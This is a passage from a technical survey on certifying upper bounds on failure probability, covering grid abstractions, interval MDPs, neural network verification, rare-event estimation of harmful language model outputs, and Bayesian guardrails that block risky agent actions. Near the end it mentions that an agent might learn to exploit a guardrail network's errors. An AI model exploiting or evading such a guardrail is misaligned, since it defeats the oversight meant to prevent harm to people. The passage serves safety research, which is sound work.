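Suppose we want to compute the walk's ten-step failure probability to within 0.001, using one representative point per cell. The error term $HKd$ must be at most 0.001. With $H = 10$ and $K \approx 4$, the distance $d$ can be at most 0.000025, so the cells can be at most 0.00005 wide. The safe set has length 2, so it needs 40,000 cells.

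For a walk in three dimensions, the same grid has $40{,}000^3 = 6.4 \times 10^{13}$ cells. Storing one eight-byte number for each would take about 500 terabytes. This grid is still slightly too coarse, because the corner of a cube is $\sqrt{3}$ times as far from its centre as the end of a one-dimensional cell is from its own. With noise of the same size in every direction, the formula requires about $3.3 \times 10^{14}$ cells.

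These numbers describe one method and are not a limit on all methods. The interval chain had an error of 0.013 with 100 cells. If the error keeps shrinking in proportion to the cell width, reducing it to 0.001 takes about 1,300 cells in one dimension, and the same grid in three dimensions has 2.2 billion. But if the three coordinates move independently, and the system fails when any of them leaves $[-1, 1]$, we don't need a three-dimensional grid. The failure probability is then $1-(1-p)^3$, where $p$ is the one-dimensional answer, which gives 0.034 for $p = 0.0116$.

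Models with finitely many states grow in the same way. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) gives the example of a model for deciding when to replace a bus engine. The model has 175 mileage levels, and one round of value iteration takes 61 microseconds. With three engines and a joint replacement decision, there are $175^3$, or about 5.4 million, combinations of mileage levels, and the computation takes days.

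### What no algorithm can avoid

Chow and Tsitsiklis (1989), in *The Complexity of Dynamic Programming*, proved a lower bound on the work that any algorithm needs for a general problem of this kind. The state is a point in an $n$-dimensional cube, and the controller picks a point in an $m$-dimensional cube. Each step has a cost, and a discount factor $\alpha$ below 1 reduces the weight of later costs. The algorithm can ask for the cost or the transition density at any point it likes, and both change at a limited rate from point to point. To find the lowest expected total cost to within $\varepsilon$, the number of questions must, in the worst case, grow at least as fast as

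$$\left(\frac{1}{(1-\alpha)^2\,\varepsilon}\right)^{2n+m}.$$

If the starting state quickly stops affecting the system, $(1-\alpha)^2$ becomes $1-\alpha$. Grid methods match both rates, so only the constants can be improved. Without a controller, $m$ is 0 and the exponent is $2n$. Halving the permitted error then multiplies the number of questions by 4 in one dimension, 64 in three and 16,384 in seven.

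The proof divides all combinations of current state, next state and control into small cubes. The exponent contains $2n$ because the transition density depends on two states. An algorithm that makes too few queries leaves many cubes unchecked. An adversary can raise the density slightly in some of these cubes and lower it in others, so that the system moves to low-cost states more often. The algorithm gets the same query results for both versions of the model and must give the same output, but the true costs differ by more than $2\varepsilon$, so its error exceeds $\varepsilon$ for at least one version.

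Chow and Tsitsiklis also remarked that the same limits hold for finding a nearly optimal strategy. In *Errata: "The Complexity of Dynamic Programming"* (2007), they conceded that their short argument doesn't establish this, but still thought it was probably true.

The theorem concerns discounted costs, so it doesn't directly cover the probability of failing within $H$ steps. The problems are similar, though, since a discount factor of 0.9 has the same effect as ending the process with probability 0.1 after each step. More importantly, the theorem covers only the worst case over all sufficiently smooth models. The hard models in the proof differ from one another in arbitrary, hard-to-find places, and there is no particular reason to expect an engineer's model of a building or a vehicle to be like that.

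Randomised algorithms are one possible way around this problem. Estimating an average to within $\varepsilon$ by random sampling takes on the order of $1/\varepsilon^2$ samples in any number of dimensions (Blondel and Tsitsiklis, 2000), and the economist John Rust used this idea to solve continuous decision problems. But the computation his method needs also depends on the steepness of the transition density, which often grows exponentially with the number of dimensions. For example, the density $2x$ on the interval from 0 to 1 has slope 2, while the joint density of ten independent copies, $2^{10} x_1 x_2 \cdots x_{10}$, has a slope that reaches 1,024 in each direction. According to *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026), researchers still debate how widely randomisation helps. Randomised answers are also accurate only with high probability, so they aren't sound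 bounds in the sense used so far.

*Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* also describes neural networks as breaking the curse of dimensionality, because a small number of weights can approximate the solution. A safety claim needs an upper bound, however, and the approximation can be too low. Turning it into an upper bound moves the difficulty to verification, because a verifier has to check the one-step inequality at every point of the $n$-dimensional space.

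Large models with a short description can sometimes be solved efficiently, but small changes to the problem can make this impossible. Blondel and Tsitsiklis discuss a decision maker who faces $N$ copies of a small Markov chain with $k$ states and may advance one copy per step. The joint model has $k^N$ states, yet a method by Gittins finds the best action in polynomial time. If the other copies also change at each step, no efficient method is known, and theory suggests that none exists. For one problem of routing customers through a network of queues, every algorithm provably takes exponential time in the worst case.

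### Storing each dimension separately

The structural IMDPs of Mathiesen and colleagues exploit noise that acts independently on each coordinate, which is a common structure. The verifier still divides the space into a grid, but for each region it stores probability intervals for each coordinate of the next state instead of for every possible next region. The adversary picks one distribution per coordinate, and the joint probabilities are the products of these distributions.

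For $N$ regions in $n$ dimensions, with the same number of divisions on each axis, an ordinary IMDP stores $2N^2$ numbers per action, while the structural version stores $2nN^{1+1/n}$. In a seven-dimensional example with eight divisions per axis, $N$ is about 2.1 million, and the count falls from 8.8 trillion to 235 million.

The products also exclude some spurious distributions. Suppose that a vehicle swerves if exactly one of its two brakes locks, and that each brake locks independently with a probability between 0.1 and 0.2. An ordinary IMDP multiplies the limits to get an interval for each joint outcome:

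| Outcome | Interval | Worst true product | Worst within the intervals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both lock | 0.01 to 0.04 | 0.04 | 0.01 |
| Only the left locks | 0.08 to 0.18 | 0.16 | 0.175 |
| Only the right locks | 0.08 to 0.18 | 0.16 | 0.175 |
| Neither locks | 0.64 to 0.81 | 0.64 | 0.64 |
| Exactly one locks | | 0.32 | 0.35 |

No pair of independent brakes produces the last column. The probability that both brakes lock would have to match a locking probability of 0.1 for each brake, while the probability that neither locks would have to match 0.2 for each.

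Finding the worst product exactly is hard because the unknown probabilities are multiplied together. Mathiesen and colleagues therefore solve for one coordinate at a time by sorting, which in effect lets the adversary see where the first coordinate lands before choosing the distribution for the second. In the example, the adversary picks 0.1 for the right brake if the left has locked and 0.2 if it hasn't, which gives a bound of 0.34. This loses some of the gain in tightness, but Mathiesen and colleagues prove that the bound is never looser than the one from multiplying the intervals.

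They compared the method with an ordinary IMDP on the same grids and got the following results. The failure bounds are averages over all undecided regions. For the car, failure includes not reaching its goal.

| System | Dimensions | Regions | Failure bound: ordinary | Structural | Memory: ordinary | Structural | Time: ordinary | Structural |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Car with learned dynamics | 3 | 25,600 | 0.784 | 0.638 | 14.3 GB | 0.35 GB | 6 min | 33 s |
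| Building automation | 4 | 1,225 | 0.910 | 0.737 | 105 MB | 3 MB | 7.6 s | 0.3 s |
| Linear system | 6 | 262,144 | none | 0.042 | 1.1 TB needed | 0.24 GB | none | 6 min |
| Linear system | 7 | 2,097,152 | none | 0.048 | 70 TB needed | 2.3 GB | none | 3.9 hours |

Some of the improvement for the building comes from computing the intervals less crudely. IMPaCT, a tool that uses numerical optimisation to find the smallest and largest joint probabilities, gives a failure bound of 0.826, roughly halfway between the other two bounds. On one two-dimensional robot, IMPaCT was very slightly tighter than the structural method.

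The six- and seven-dimensional results are impressive for this field, but they don't show that the method can handle every system of that size. Eight divisions per axis are too few to give a useful bound for a system that needs a fine grid, and doubling them in seven dimensions multiplies the number of regions by 128. The time for each round still grows roughly with the square of the number of regions, so the method reduces memory use much more than running time. It also requires independent noise, or a mixture of distributions that each have independent noise.

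*ARCH-COMP25 Category Report* (Abate, Akbarzadeh and colleagues, 2025) describes two other tools that save memory differently. AMYTISS can recompute each transition probability when it needs it instead of storing it, which adds no slack but repeats work at every time step. SySCoRe can first replace the system with one that has fewer dimensions, but it then has to lower the certified success probability to allow for the difference between the two systems.

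Mathiesen and colleagues also compared their method with SySCoRe's grid, without that reduction, on a two-dimensional parking problem over 100 steps. With 2,500 regions, the average gap was 0.020 for the structural IMDP and 0.265 for SySCoRe. But SySCoRe uses far less memory per region. It reached a gap of 0.006 with 360,000 regions and 115 MB, while the structural IMDP needed 938 MB for a gap of 0.007. Using many regions that each take little memory therefore works well in two dimensions. The structural IMDP should have the advantage in seven dimensions because it needs fewer divisions per axis, but SySCoRe's grid supports only two dimensions, so this could not be tested directly.

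Barrier functions don't need a grid. A polynomial barrier function of degree 4 has 330 coefficients in seven variables and 316,251 in fifty, which is large but far fewer than the 10^50 cells of a grid with ten divisions in each of fifty dimensions. Barrier functions still have the weakness we saw with the random walk, where one limit on the average rise had to cover the worst point of the whole safe set.

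Abate and colleagues report on a friendly competition between such tools, and its benchmarks give an idea of the usual scale. Ten of the twelve established benchmarks have at most seven continuous variables. The other two have 11 and 50, and the largest is a linear chain of integrators. Some tools can handle only reduced versions of certain benchmarks, so a tool listed for a benchmark may not have certified the full-size version.

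### Splitting a system into components

A contract for a component consists of an assumption about its inputs and a guarantee about its behaviour. For example, a contract for one room might be that if the neighbouring rooms stay between 18 and 22 degrees, this room does too, except with probability 0.001. The verifier can then analyse one room at a time. In the earlier temperature benchmark, four rooms with 12 temperature intervals each gave 20,737 regions, whereas four separate models would have about 13 regions each.

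If every component has such a contract, the failure probability of the whole system is at most the sum of the individual ones. To see why, consider the first step in which any component leaves its range. Up to that step, all the assumptions held, so this component has broken its own contract. (The argument requires that each component reacts only to the previous positions of the others.)

Adding the probabilities makes the bound loose when failures coincide. Suppose that twenty components each fail with probability 0.001, so the sum is 0.02. If they fail independently, the true probability that at least one fails is 0.0198. If a shared power supply causes all the failures, so that the components fail together, the true probability is 0.001 and the sum is twenty times the true probability.

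The assumptions can loosen the bound much more. Suppose that two components start at 0. In each step, each moves to half its own position plus 0.3 times the other's, plus normal noise with standard deviation 0.1. The system fails if either leaves $[-1, 1]$ within 100 steps. The proof of the first component's contract can use only the assumption that the second is somewhere in $[-1, 1]$, so it must cover the case where the second is at 1 in every step. In that case, the first component is pulled towards 0.6 and fails with probability about 0.024. The bound for the pair is about 0.05. In the actual system, both components stay close to 0, and the failure probability is below one in a billion.

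The bound is sound, but the contract omits the fact that the neighbour is almost never near the edge. A more detailed contract could also limit how often the neighbour is far from 0, but each component would then need a larger model. Contracts therefore work best where components influence each other weakly.

### Exploring only the likely states

A verifier can also leave out most of the states. It builds the model outwards from the initial state, stops at states that the system is unlikely to reach, and counts reaching any of them as failure. The upper bound is sound because the true probability of failure from those states can't exceed 1. Leaving states out loosens the bound by at most the probability of reaching the omitted part. If the environment makes choices, that probability must be the maximum over all its strategies.

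Take a machine with thirty parts that break independently during a mission. Of the billion or so combinations of working and broken parts, the verifier examines only those with few broken parts:

| Probability that a part breaks | Broken parts examined | Combinations examined | Slack at most |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | up to 2 | 466 | 0.000004 |
| 0.001 | up to 3 | 4,526 | 0.00000003 |
| 0.1 | up to 2 | 466 | 0.59 |
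| 0.1 | up to 9 | 23 million | 0.0005 |

With reliable parts, fewer than 500 combinations out of a billion are enough for a risk threshold of 0.001. They may not be enough for a threshold of one in a million, because the omitted combinations contribute up to four in a million. With unreliable parts, the probability is spread over so many combinations that the number needed falls by only a factor of 47.

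Verifiers of continuous systems usually do something similar without calling it exploration. For example, Mathiesen and colleagues choose a bounded region of interest and treat leaving it as failure. For questions without a time limit, counting omitted states as failure can make the bound vacuous. The system with spare parts from the section on refinement either runs out of spares or eventually exceeds any given number of them, so counting large stocks as failure gives an upper bound of 1.

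### Neural networks inside the world model

A world model can contain a neural network as a controller or as a learned description of how the system moves. To build an abstraction, the verifier needs a range that contains every output of the network for inputs from a given region. The exact range is hard to compute, even though the network is a fixed function, so verifiers compute a larger but easier one.

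A common type of neuron computes a weighted sum $z$ of its inputs and outputs $\max(0, z)$. The simplest method passes intervals through the network one neuron at a time. It is sound and fast, but like the interval abstractions it forgets how quantities are related. Suppose that a system moves from $x$ to $x + u$, where a small network computes the control

$$u = -0.5\max(0, x) + 0.5\max(0, -x).$$

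This equals $-0.5x$, so the system halves its distance from 0 in every step. If $x$ lies between -1 and 1, the method finds that $u$ lies between -0.5 and 0.5. It then adds the two ranges as if $x$ could be 1 while $u$ is 0.5, and the new position appears to lie between -1.5 and 1.5. Repeating the calculation gives:

| Steps | True range | Range from intervals |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | ±0.5 | ±1.5 |
| 5 | ±0.03 | ±7.6 |
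| 10 | ±0.001 | ±57.7 |

More precise methods bound each neuron's output between two straight lines, which keep track of how it depends on $x$. With well-chosen lines, these methods recover the true range here. In general their bounds are somewhat loose, because a straight line can't follow the bend in $\max(0, z)$. For an input between $-r$ and $r$, the upper line is $r/2$ too high at the bend. If the input stays on one side of zero, the lines are exact. Smaller regions therefore give tighter bounds, because fewer neurons cross the bend and those that do have a smaller error, but the number of regions grows exponentially with the number of dimensions.

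A grid prevents the runaway growth in the table because each step starts again from a cell of fixed size, but the errors still accumulate in the probabilities. Suppose a network computes the average next position of the random walk, and the verifier can bound its output only to within 0.01. The adversary can then push the walk outwards by 0.01 in every step, just as it could with cells of width 0.02. This roughly doubles the ten-step failure probability, even before adding the slack from the grid itself.

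Mathiesen and colleagues tested their structural method on a four-dimensional neural network model of a pole balanced on a moving cart. With 192,000 regions and a horizon of ten steps, the average certified probability of staying safe was 0.004, so the upper bound on failure was 0.996. The ordinary IMDP certified 0.000 to three decimal places. The structural method took 13 minutes and the ordinary IMDP took nearly 12 hours, but both bounds are vacuous for almost all purposes. The average gap was 0.76, so the result doesn't show that the system is dangerous. The bound was better for the three-dimensional car in the earlier table, whose learned model combines a neural network with a statistical method called a Gaussian process.

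These cases are small by the standards of machine learning, and the seven-dimensional linear system did far better than either. A separate competition category covers neural networks that control physical systems. Its tools mostly check whether a violation is possible from a given set of starting states, which avoids bounding a probability. In 2026, participants applied four tools to 12 benchmarks, according to *ARCH26* (2026), EasyChair's listing of the workshop's papers.

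### Short proofs about small transformers

The methods so far treat a network as an arbitrary collection of weights. Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, asked whether understanding how a network works reduces the computation needed to prove something about it. Mechanistic interpretability is the attempt to work out the algorithm that a network's weights implement. They used small transformers, the type of network behind current language models, trained to output the largest number in a short list. They bounded accuracy on random lists from below, and one minus that bound is an upper bound on the probability of a wrong answer.

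The most direct proof runs the network on every possible list. This gives the exact accuracy, but the number of lists grows exponentially with their length. There are 16.8 million possible lists of four numbers between 0 and 63. A shorter proof has to handle many lists together, which introduces slack, just as grouping states does. Gross and colleagues wrote 102 computer-assisted proof strategies and tried them on 151 trained networks. Shorter proofs tended to give looser bounds, but among proofs of similar length, those based on a more faithful account of the network gave tighter ones.

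They identified compounding, structureless errors as the main obstacle. A short proof typically replaces part of the network with a simpler approximation and bounds the remainder by its worst case. Suppose the right answer leads by 5 points and the proof has four remainders, each of which could shift the lead by up to 2. In the worst case they reduce the lead by 8, so the proof can't certify the answer. The remainders may mostly cancel in the actual network, but a proof that examined them in enough detail to show this would no longer be short.

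In *Unifying and Verifying Mechanistic Interpretations*, Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024) applied the approach to networks with one hidden layer that learned to combine rearrangements of five objects. Their proof ran three times faster than checking all 14,400 possible inputs and certified at least 95% accuracy for 45% of the networks. They could not get useful bounds from earlier explanations of how such networks work.

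## Statistical and Bayesian bounds as alternatives

The bounds so far are certain relative to the world model, as a Level 9 verifier's must be, but they become loose or hard to compute as models grow. An analyst who accepts a small chance that the bound is wrong can estimate it from random samples instead. This can give a much tighter bound with much less computation, but the bound covers fewer of the ways the system might fail.

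### What clean runs prove

Suppose we simulate a system $n$ times, independently and from the same starting state, and no run fails. If the failure probability is $p$, the chance of such a clean record is $(1-p)^n$. The 95% upper bound is the value of $p$ at which this chance is exactly 5%:

$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{-\ln 0.05}{n} \approx \frac{3}{n}.$$

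*Estimating the chances of something that hasn't happened yet* (Cook, 2010) derives the $3/n$ rule this way. The standard confidence interval formula doesn't help here because it gives an interval of zero width when there are no failures. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* (Winkler, Smith and Fryback, 2022) calls the rule very accurate for large $n$. To certify a threshold of $10^{-6}$, we need about three million runs without a failure. One failure raises the bound to about $4.7/n$, and two raise it to $6.3/n$.

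The 95% describes the test rather than the system. A system whose failure probability exceeds $3/n$ passes at most 5% of the time, so if a company tests twenty such systems, one of them may well pass. For a chance of error $\beta$, the 3 becomes $\ln(1/\beta)$, so the number of runs needed grows slowly as $\beta$ shrinks. For a bound of $10^{-6}$, reducing $\beta$ from 5% to one in a million takes 13.8 million runs instead of three million.

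The number of dimensions doesn't appear in the formula because we record only whether each run failed. For the random walk that fails within ten steps with probability 0.0116, 10,000 runs typically give a 95% bound of about 0.0135, while the grid with 100 cells gave 0.025. If a fifty-dimensional system fails equally often, 10,000 runs give an equally precise estimate, although each run takes longer to simulate. Simulation takes much more computation when the threshold is low, because lowering it by a factor of ten requires ten times as many runs.

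Every simulation run also has to end. The slow system from earlier, which at each step fails with probability $10^{-7}$ and becomes safe with the same probability, takes five million steps per run on average. For systems that may never settle, simulation can be used only for questions with a finite horizon.

### Choices that a simulation has to make

A simulator needs a rule for every choice in the model, and the bound holds only for that rule. If the simulator tosses a coin in each cycle to decide whether the machine runs fast or slow, the failure probability is 0.25. More runs will estimate this figure more precisely, but the maximum over all strategies is 0.5.

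The difference can be far larger. Suppose the environment makes thirty yes-or-no choices, and exactly one sequence of choices causes failure. Random choices produce that sequence about once in a billion runs, so three million runs will almost certainly contain no failures and give a bound of $10^{-6}$. This bound is correct if the environment chooses at random, but an environment that always follows the failing sequence fails with probability 1.

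The analyst can simulate many strategies and keep the worst result, but this only shows that the maximum is at least about that high. An upper bound must also cover the strategies nobody tried. The same problem applies to the starting state. For the random walk, we knew that the ends of the starting range were the worst places to start, but in a complicated model we usually wouldn't know the worst starting state.

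The simulator must also match the world model. If it replaces smooth motion with coarse time steps, for example, the bound applies to the coarse version.

### Importance sampling and splitting

Rare-event methods aim to estimate a small probability without simulating millions of runs that don't fail. Importance sampling simulates a changed system, called the proposal, in which failure is more common. It weights each failing run by the run's probability in the original system divided by its probability under the proposal. If the proposal can produce every failing run, the estimate is unbiased, meaning its average over many repetitions approaches the true value.

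A single estimate can still be badly wrong and look precise. Suppose a system can fail by two routes, and the proposal makes only one of them more common:

| Route | True probability | Probability under the proposal | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.0000001 | 0.5 | 0.0000002 |
| B | 0.0000009 | 0.0000009 | 1 |

In 10,000 samples, about 5,000 fail by route A, and there is a 99% chance that none fails by route B. If none does, the estimate is $10^{-7}$ with an apparent standard error of 1%, while the true failure probability is $10^{-6}$. In the remaining 1% of cases, one failure by route B raises the estimate to about $10^{-4}$. These rare overestimates make the method unbiased.

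Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026), in *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*, split the variance into two parts that show what went wrong. Let $\mu$ be the true probability, $N$ the number of samples and $r$ the probability of failure under the proposal. Then

$$\mathrm{Var}(\hat\mu) = \frac{\mu^2}{N}\left[\frac{1-r}{r} + \frac{\chi^2}{r}\right],$$

where $\chi^2$ measures how differently the original system and the proposal divide probability among the failing runs. In the example, the first term in the brackets is 1 and the second is about 900,000, so the true standard error is about 9.5 times the failure probability. A batch without route B reveals only the first term. As Yang and colleagues point out, samples from the proposal tend to miss exactly the runs that contribute most to $\chi^2$, so the estimate of the error is least reliable where the proposal is worst.

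Splitting leaves the system unchanged and approaches failure through a series of intermediate events $F_1, F_2, \dots, F_m$, each of which requires the one before:

$$P(F_m) = P(F_1)\prod_{j=2}^{m} P(F_j \mid F_{j-1}).$$

Six stages with probability 0.1 each give an overall probability of $10^{-6}$, and a few hundred runs are enough to estimate a probability of 0.1. The program keeps the runs that reach the next stage, copies them to replace the others, and continues. But if most failures begin with a rare early event that doesn't look like progress towards failure, the program may discard those runs at the first stage. The final stage can then contain hundreds of failing runs that all descend from a few early runs, and treating them as independent overstates the certainty of the result.

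### Rare outputs of language models

Several groups have recently applied these methods to language models, which have far too many possible outputs for a grid. Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026), in *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, cite a report that ChatGPT receives over 2.5 billion messages a day. At that volume, a response with probability $10^{-6}$ would occur about 2,500 times a day.

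Liu and colleagues use a form of splitting. They pause the model at intervals while it writes, group the unfinished responses by how likely they seem to end badly, and continue about equally many from each group. Each response carries a weight, and the total weight of a group stays the same when its responses are copied or dropped. The estimate is therefore unbiased however well or badly the groups are chosen. In one test, a small model continued a children's story, and the rare event was a toxic continuation. About a million ordinary samples gave a reference probability of $1.24 \times 10^{-5}$. The other methods used 14,336 samples per estimate:

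| Method | Average estimate (×10⁻⁵) | Standard deviation of one estimate (×10⁻⁵) |
|---|---|---|
| Direct simulation (calculated) | 1.24 | 2.9 |
| Twisted SMC, with a learned proposal | 1.37 | 4.3 |
| LMTailRisk, with a learned proposal | 1.67 | 3.7 |
| Splitting, grouped by toxicity score only | 1.86 | 4.8 |
| Splitting, grouped first by the model's internal state | 1.29 | 2.0 |

The best version needs about half as many samples as direct simulation for the same precision. On this prompt, the other three versions give more variable estimates than direct simulation. Even for the best version, the typical error of a single estimate is larger than the probability being estimated.

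They also tested requests for harmful content on Llama-3.1-8B, with 1,024 samples per estimate. For disinformation and for hate and harassment, every method's average estimate was below the reference value and so was not an upper bound on it. The best came within 16%.

Yang and colleagues estimate the probabilities of much rarer events by retraining the model to produce the rare output more often, then using the retrained model as the proposal. They tested over 300 events, some as rare as $10^{-9}$, on models with 120 million and 2.6 billion parameters. For one family of events with probabilities between $10^{-9}$ and $10^{-7}$, the method was on average over 800 times as efficient as direct simulation, with training included. On the smaller model, with 128 samples per estimate and events rarer than $10^{-7}$, 95% of repeated estimates were typically within a factor of about 16 of the true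 value. Yang and colleagues could measure this error because they chose events whose probabilities they could establish independently. The error can't be measured this way for a failure of unknown probability.

Estimators also differ in the direction of their errors, which matters for a safety claim. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (Parulekar and Liu, 2026) compares methods on a benchmark by Wu and Hilton, where the task is to estimate how often a random input makes a given token the model's top prediction. The reference values come from 4.3 billion random inputs, so the value for an event with probability $10^{-9}$ is based on only about four occurrences.

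- Importance sampling over inputs often found no input that triggers the rarest tokens and returned zero.
- An older method splits the model's internal activations into two components and recombines them as if they were independent. It overestimated, most of all for the rarest tokens.
- Parulekar and Liu's own splitting method was less biased, but its errors varied more from token to token, with some severe underestimates. They trace these to a poor model of how activations are distributed.

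The splitting method usually performs better when overestimates and underestimates are penalized equally. When underestimates are penalized much more heavily, the older method performs better because it tends to overestimate. That tendency was observed on one benchmark and does not guarantee an overestimate for the next event.

The result also depends on which inputs count as typical. Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, use splitting to estimate how often prompts cause extremely long or repetitive answers. Their method needs only the model's responses, so they could apply it to GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, with as few as 200 evaluations. A second language model turns random vectors into prompts, and the estimates varied substantially with the choice of that model. The estimates are useful for comparing models on the same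 prompts, but Eshra and colleagues warn against reading them as rates in actual use.

### Interval models built from samples

By sampling single transitions instead of whole runs, an analyst can bound the worst case over all strategies. The analyst samples each action in each abstract state many times, computes a confidence interval for every transition probability, and solves the resulting interval MDP. If every interval contains the true probability, the upper bound is sound for every strategy.

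All the intervals have to be right at once, so the permitted chance of error is divided among them. If each of $m$ intervals is wrong with probability at most $\beta/m$, the chance that at least one is wrong is at most $\beta$. *Robust Parameter Learning for Uncertain MDPs* (2026) divides the error this way among all combinations of state, action and next state, and the tool paper *DARSY* (2026) does the same for the intervals of a continuous system.

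Dividing the error so finely widens the intervals less than one might expect. The largest drone model in *Automata-Theoretic Verification of Interval Markov Decision Processes* has 14.9 million transitions. With $\beta = 0.05$, each interval may be wrong with probability $3.4 \times 10^{-9}$, split equally between its lower and upper limits. If a transition never occurs in $N$ samples, its upper limit is then about $20/N$, compared with $3/N$ for a single bound with error probability $\beta$.

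These are Clopper–Pearson intervals, which use the exact distribution of the number of occurrences. For transitions that never occur in the samples, they are far tighter than the fixed margin $\epsilon$ in the earlier unicycle example. With a million samples and a one-in-a-million chance of error, the upper limit falls from 0.0027 to 0.0000145. *Interval POMDP Shielding for Imperfect-Perception Agents* (2026) prefers them to the popular Wilson intervals, which are approximate and can be wrong more often than stated. After $n$ runs without a failure, the 95% Wilson bound is about $2.7/n$, but a system with a failure rate slightly above that would complete $n$ runs without a failure 6.7% of the time, more than the stated 5%.

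The upper limit never reaches zero, however large $N$ is. *Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that sampling alone can't prove that a transition is impossible. Over an infinite horizon, even a tiny upper limit on the probability of failing can push the bound to 1, so the analyst needs other knowledge about the system, such as a known minimum probability for every possible transition. If that minimum is 0.01, the chance that a given possible transition stays unseen in 2,000 samples is at most about two in a billion.

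Another option is to use knowledge of the dynamics. *Automata-Theoretic Verification of Interval Markov Decision Processes* contrasts two constructions. In the first, the system is linear with known equations, and only the noise distribution is unknown. The equations determine which transitions exist, and samples are used to estimate their probabilities. With enough samples, the IMDP is stable, so the adversary can't remove a transition. In the second, the system is nonlinear and unknown, apart from a limit on how fast it changes from point to point. The analyst must then enlarge the reachable sets, which can add transitions that never appear in the data. The probability intervals for these transitions may start at zero, so the model may be unstable and need the more computationally demanding methods for games.

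With fewer intervals, each gets a larger share of the permitted error. *DARSY* uses one batch of samples to select which next regions to list and an independent batch to compute their intervals. It assigns the probability of landing anywhere else to a single state that counts as failure, which keeps the bound sound. *Data-Driven Factored Abstractions of Stochastic Systems* (2026) estimates intervals for each coordinate separately instead of one for each next region. In seven dimensions with eight divisions per axis, this reduces the number of intervals per region and action from 2.1 million to 56. With one action and $\beta = 0.05$, the upper limit on the probability of an event that never appears in the samples falls from about $33/N$ to $22/N$.

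Unlike sampling whole runs, sampling for an abstraction gets harder as the number of dimensions grows, because every region needs its own data unless the noise is the same everywhere.

### A cautious but plausible theory

Interval models assume that the analyst knows the states and can sample every action. Neither assumption holds for an AI system in an open-ended setting, where trying a dangerous action could cause the harm that the bound is meant to help prevent. In *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?*, Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2024) start instead from a list of theories about the world, each of which assigns probabilities to observations and to harm. They assume that one of the theories is true, without knowing which. Each theory has a prior probability, which Bayes' rule updates to a posterior probability as data arrive.

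Suppose the data leave three theories, and they disagree about a proposed action:

| Theory | Posterior probability | Probability of harm | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.90 | 0.001 | 0.0009 |
| B | 0.09 | 0.2 | 0.018 |
| C | 0.01 | 0.9 | 0.009 |

The posterior-weighted average probability of harm is 0.028. The true value is 0.2 if B is right and 0.9 if C is right, so this average is not an upper bound. Taking the most pessimistic theory gives 0.9, but if the list of theories is long enough, then for every action at least one theory will predict disaster.

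Bengio and colleagues propose using the theory with the largest product, which is both cautious and plausible. In this example, that theory is B, which gives a bound of 0.2. They prove that, with enough data, the bound chosen this way is at least the true probability of harm. The proof assumes that the observations are independent draws from one fixed distribution, that the list is countable, that no two theories make the same predictions, and that the true theory is on the list with a positive prior. The posterior of the true theory then tends to 1, so its product eventually becomes the largest. The theorem doesn't give the amount of data needed. With only the data in the table, the bound of 0.2 is too low if C is true.

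Independence is unrealistic for an agent whose actions affect what it sees next. For that case, they use a set of plausible theories controlled by a number $\alpha$ between 0 and 1. We list the theories from most to least probable and keep each one whose posterior is at least $\alpha$ times the total posterior of the list up to and including it. The bound is the highest probability of harm among the theories we keep:

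| $\alpha$ | Theories kept | Bound on harm |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | A | 0.001 |
| 0.05 | A and B | 0.2 |
| 0.005 | A, B and C | 0.9 |

If $\alpha$ is less than $\delta$ times the prior of the true theory, then with probability at least $1-\delta$ this bound holds at every time and for every action. When the data come from the true theory, the reciprocal of its posterior never rises on average, so the chance that this reciprocal ever grows by a factor of $1/\delta$ is at most $\delta$. Therefore, with probability at least $1-\delta$, the posterior of the true theory never falls below $\delta$ times its prior, which is more than $\alpha$, and the set always includes the true theory.

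With three theories that start equally likely and $\delta = 0.05$, $\alpha$ must be below 0.017. Only 0.005 qualifies among the values in the table, so the guaranteed bound is 0.9. If A is true, this is 900 times the real risk. Adding theories makes this worse because each one starts with a smaller prior, so $\alpha$ must be smaller and theories with almost no support remain in the set.

The experiment shows both kinds of error. An agent chooses repeatedly among ten actions whose average rewards depend on an unknown string of ten bits, so there are 1,024 theories. If a reward exceeds a certain limit, the game ends in an explosion, which counts as harm. A guardrail blocks every action whose estimated probability of harm exceeds a threshold. In 10,000 games per setting, a small $\alpha$ blocked almost all actions, so there were few explosions and little reward. With $\alpha$ near 1, the guardrail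 rarely blocked anything and explosions were frequent. When an action's true probability of harm was 0.5, the estimate was usually too low at large $\alpha$. At intermediate values of $\alpha$, the method did about as well as the plain posterior average, sometimes better and sometimes worse.

The theorem guarantees the bound with 95% probability in this game only if $\alpha$ is below 0.00005, and it guarantees nothing if $\alpha$ is above about 0.001. For larger values of $\alpha$, the bound held much more often in practice than the theorem guarantees, but mainly because it overestimated the risk of fairly safe actions.

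Even a guardrail that used the true theory allowed many explosions at a threshold of 0.1. The threshold applies to each action separately, and if 25 actions each carry a 0.1 risk, the probability of harm is 0.93. Limiting the risk over a whole horizon requires a much lower threshold per action.

Bengio and colleagues list further obstacles. Exact posteriors are intractable for realistic sets of theories, so a neural network would have to estimate them, and the agent might learn to exploit the network's errors. Finding the most cautious plausible theory is also a hard search problem, and if the search misses that theory, the resulting bound is too low. There is no known limit yet on how much the method can overestimate the probability of harm.

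### Bounding the chance of a dangerous predictor

Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026), in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, develop the idea of a neural network that estimates the posterior and also serves as the guardrail. Their theorem bounds the probability that training produces a dangerous predictor, which is one that lets through harm above a set level by underestimating it:

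$$P(\text{dangerous predictor}) \le C_{\text{bad}} \times R_{\text{shell}}.$$

Suppose all possible predictors are grouped by their score on the training objective. $R_{\text{shell}}$ is the largest share of dangerous predictors that any group would have if training did not favour any predictor within it. $C_{\text{bad}}$ is the largest factor by which training can increase a group's dangerous share.

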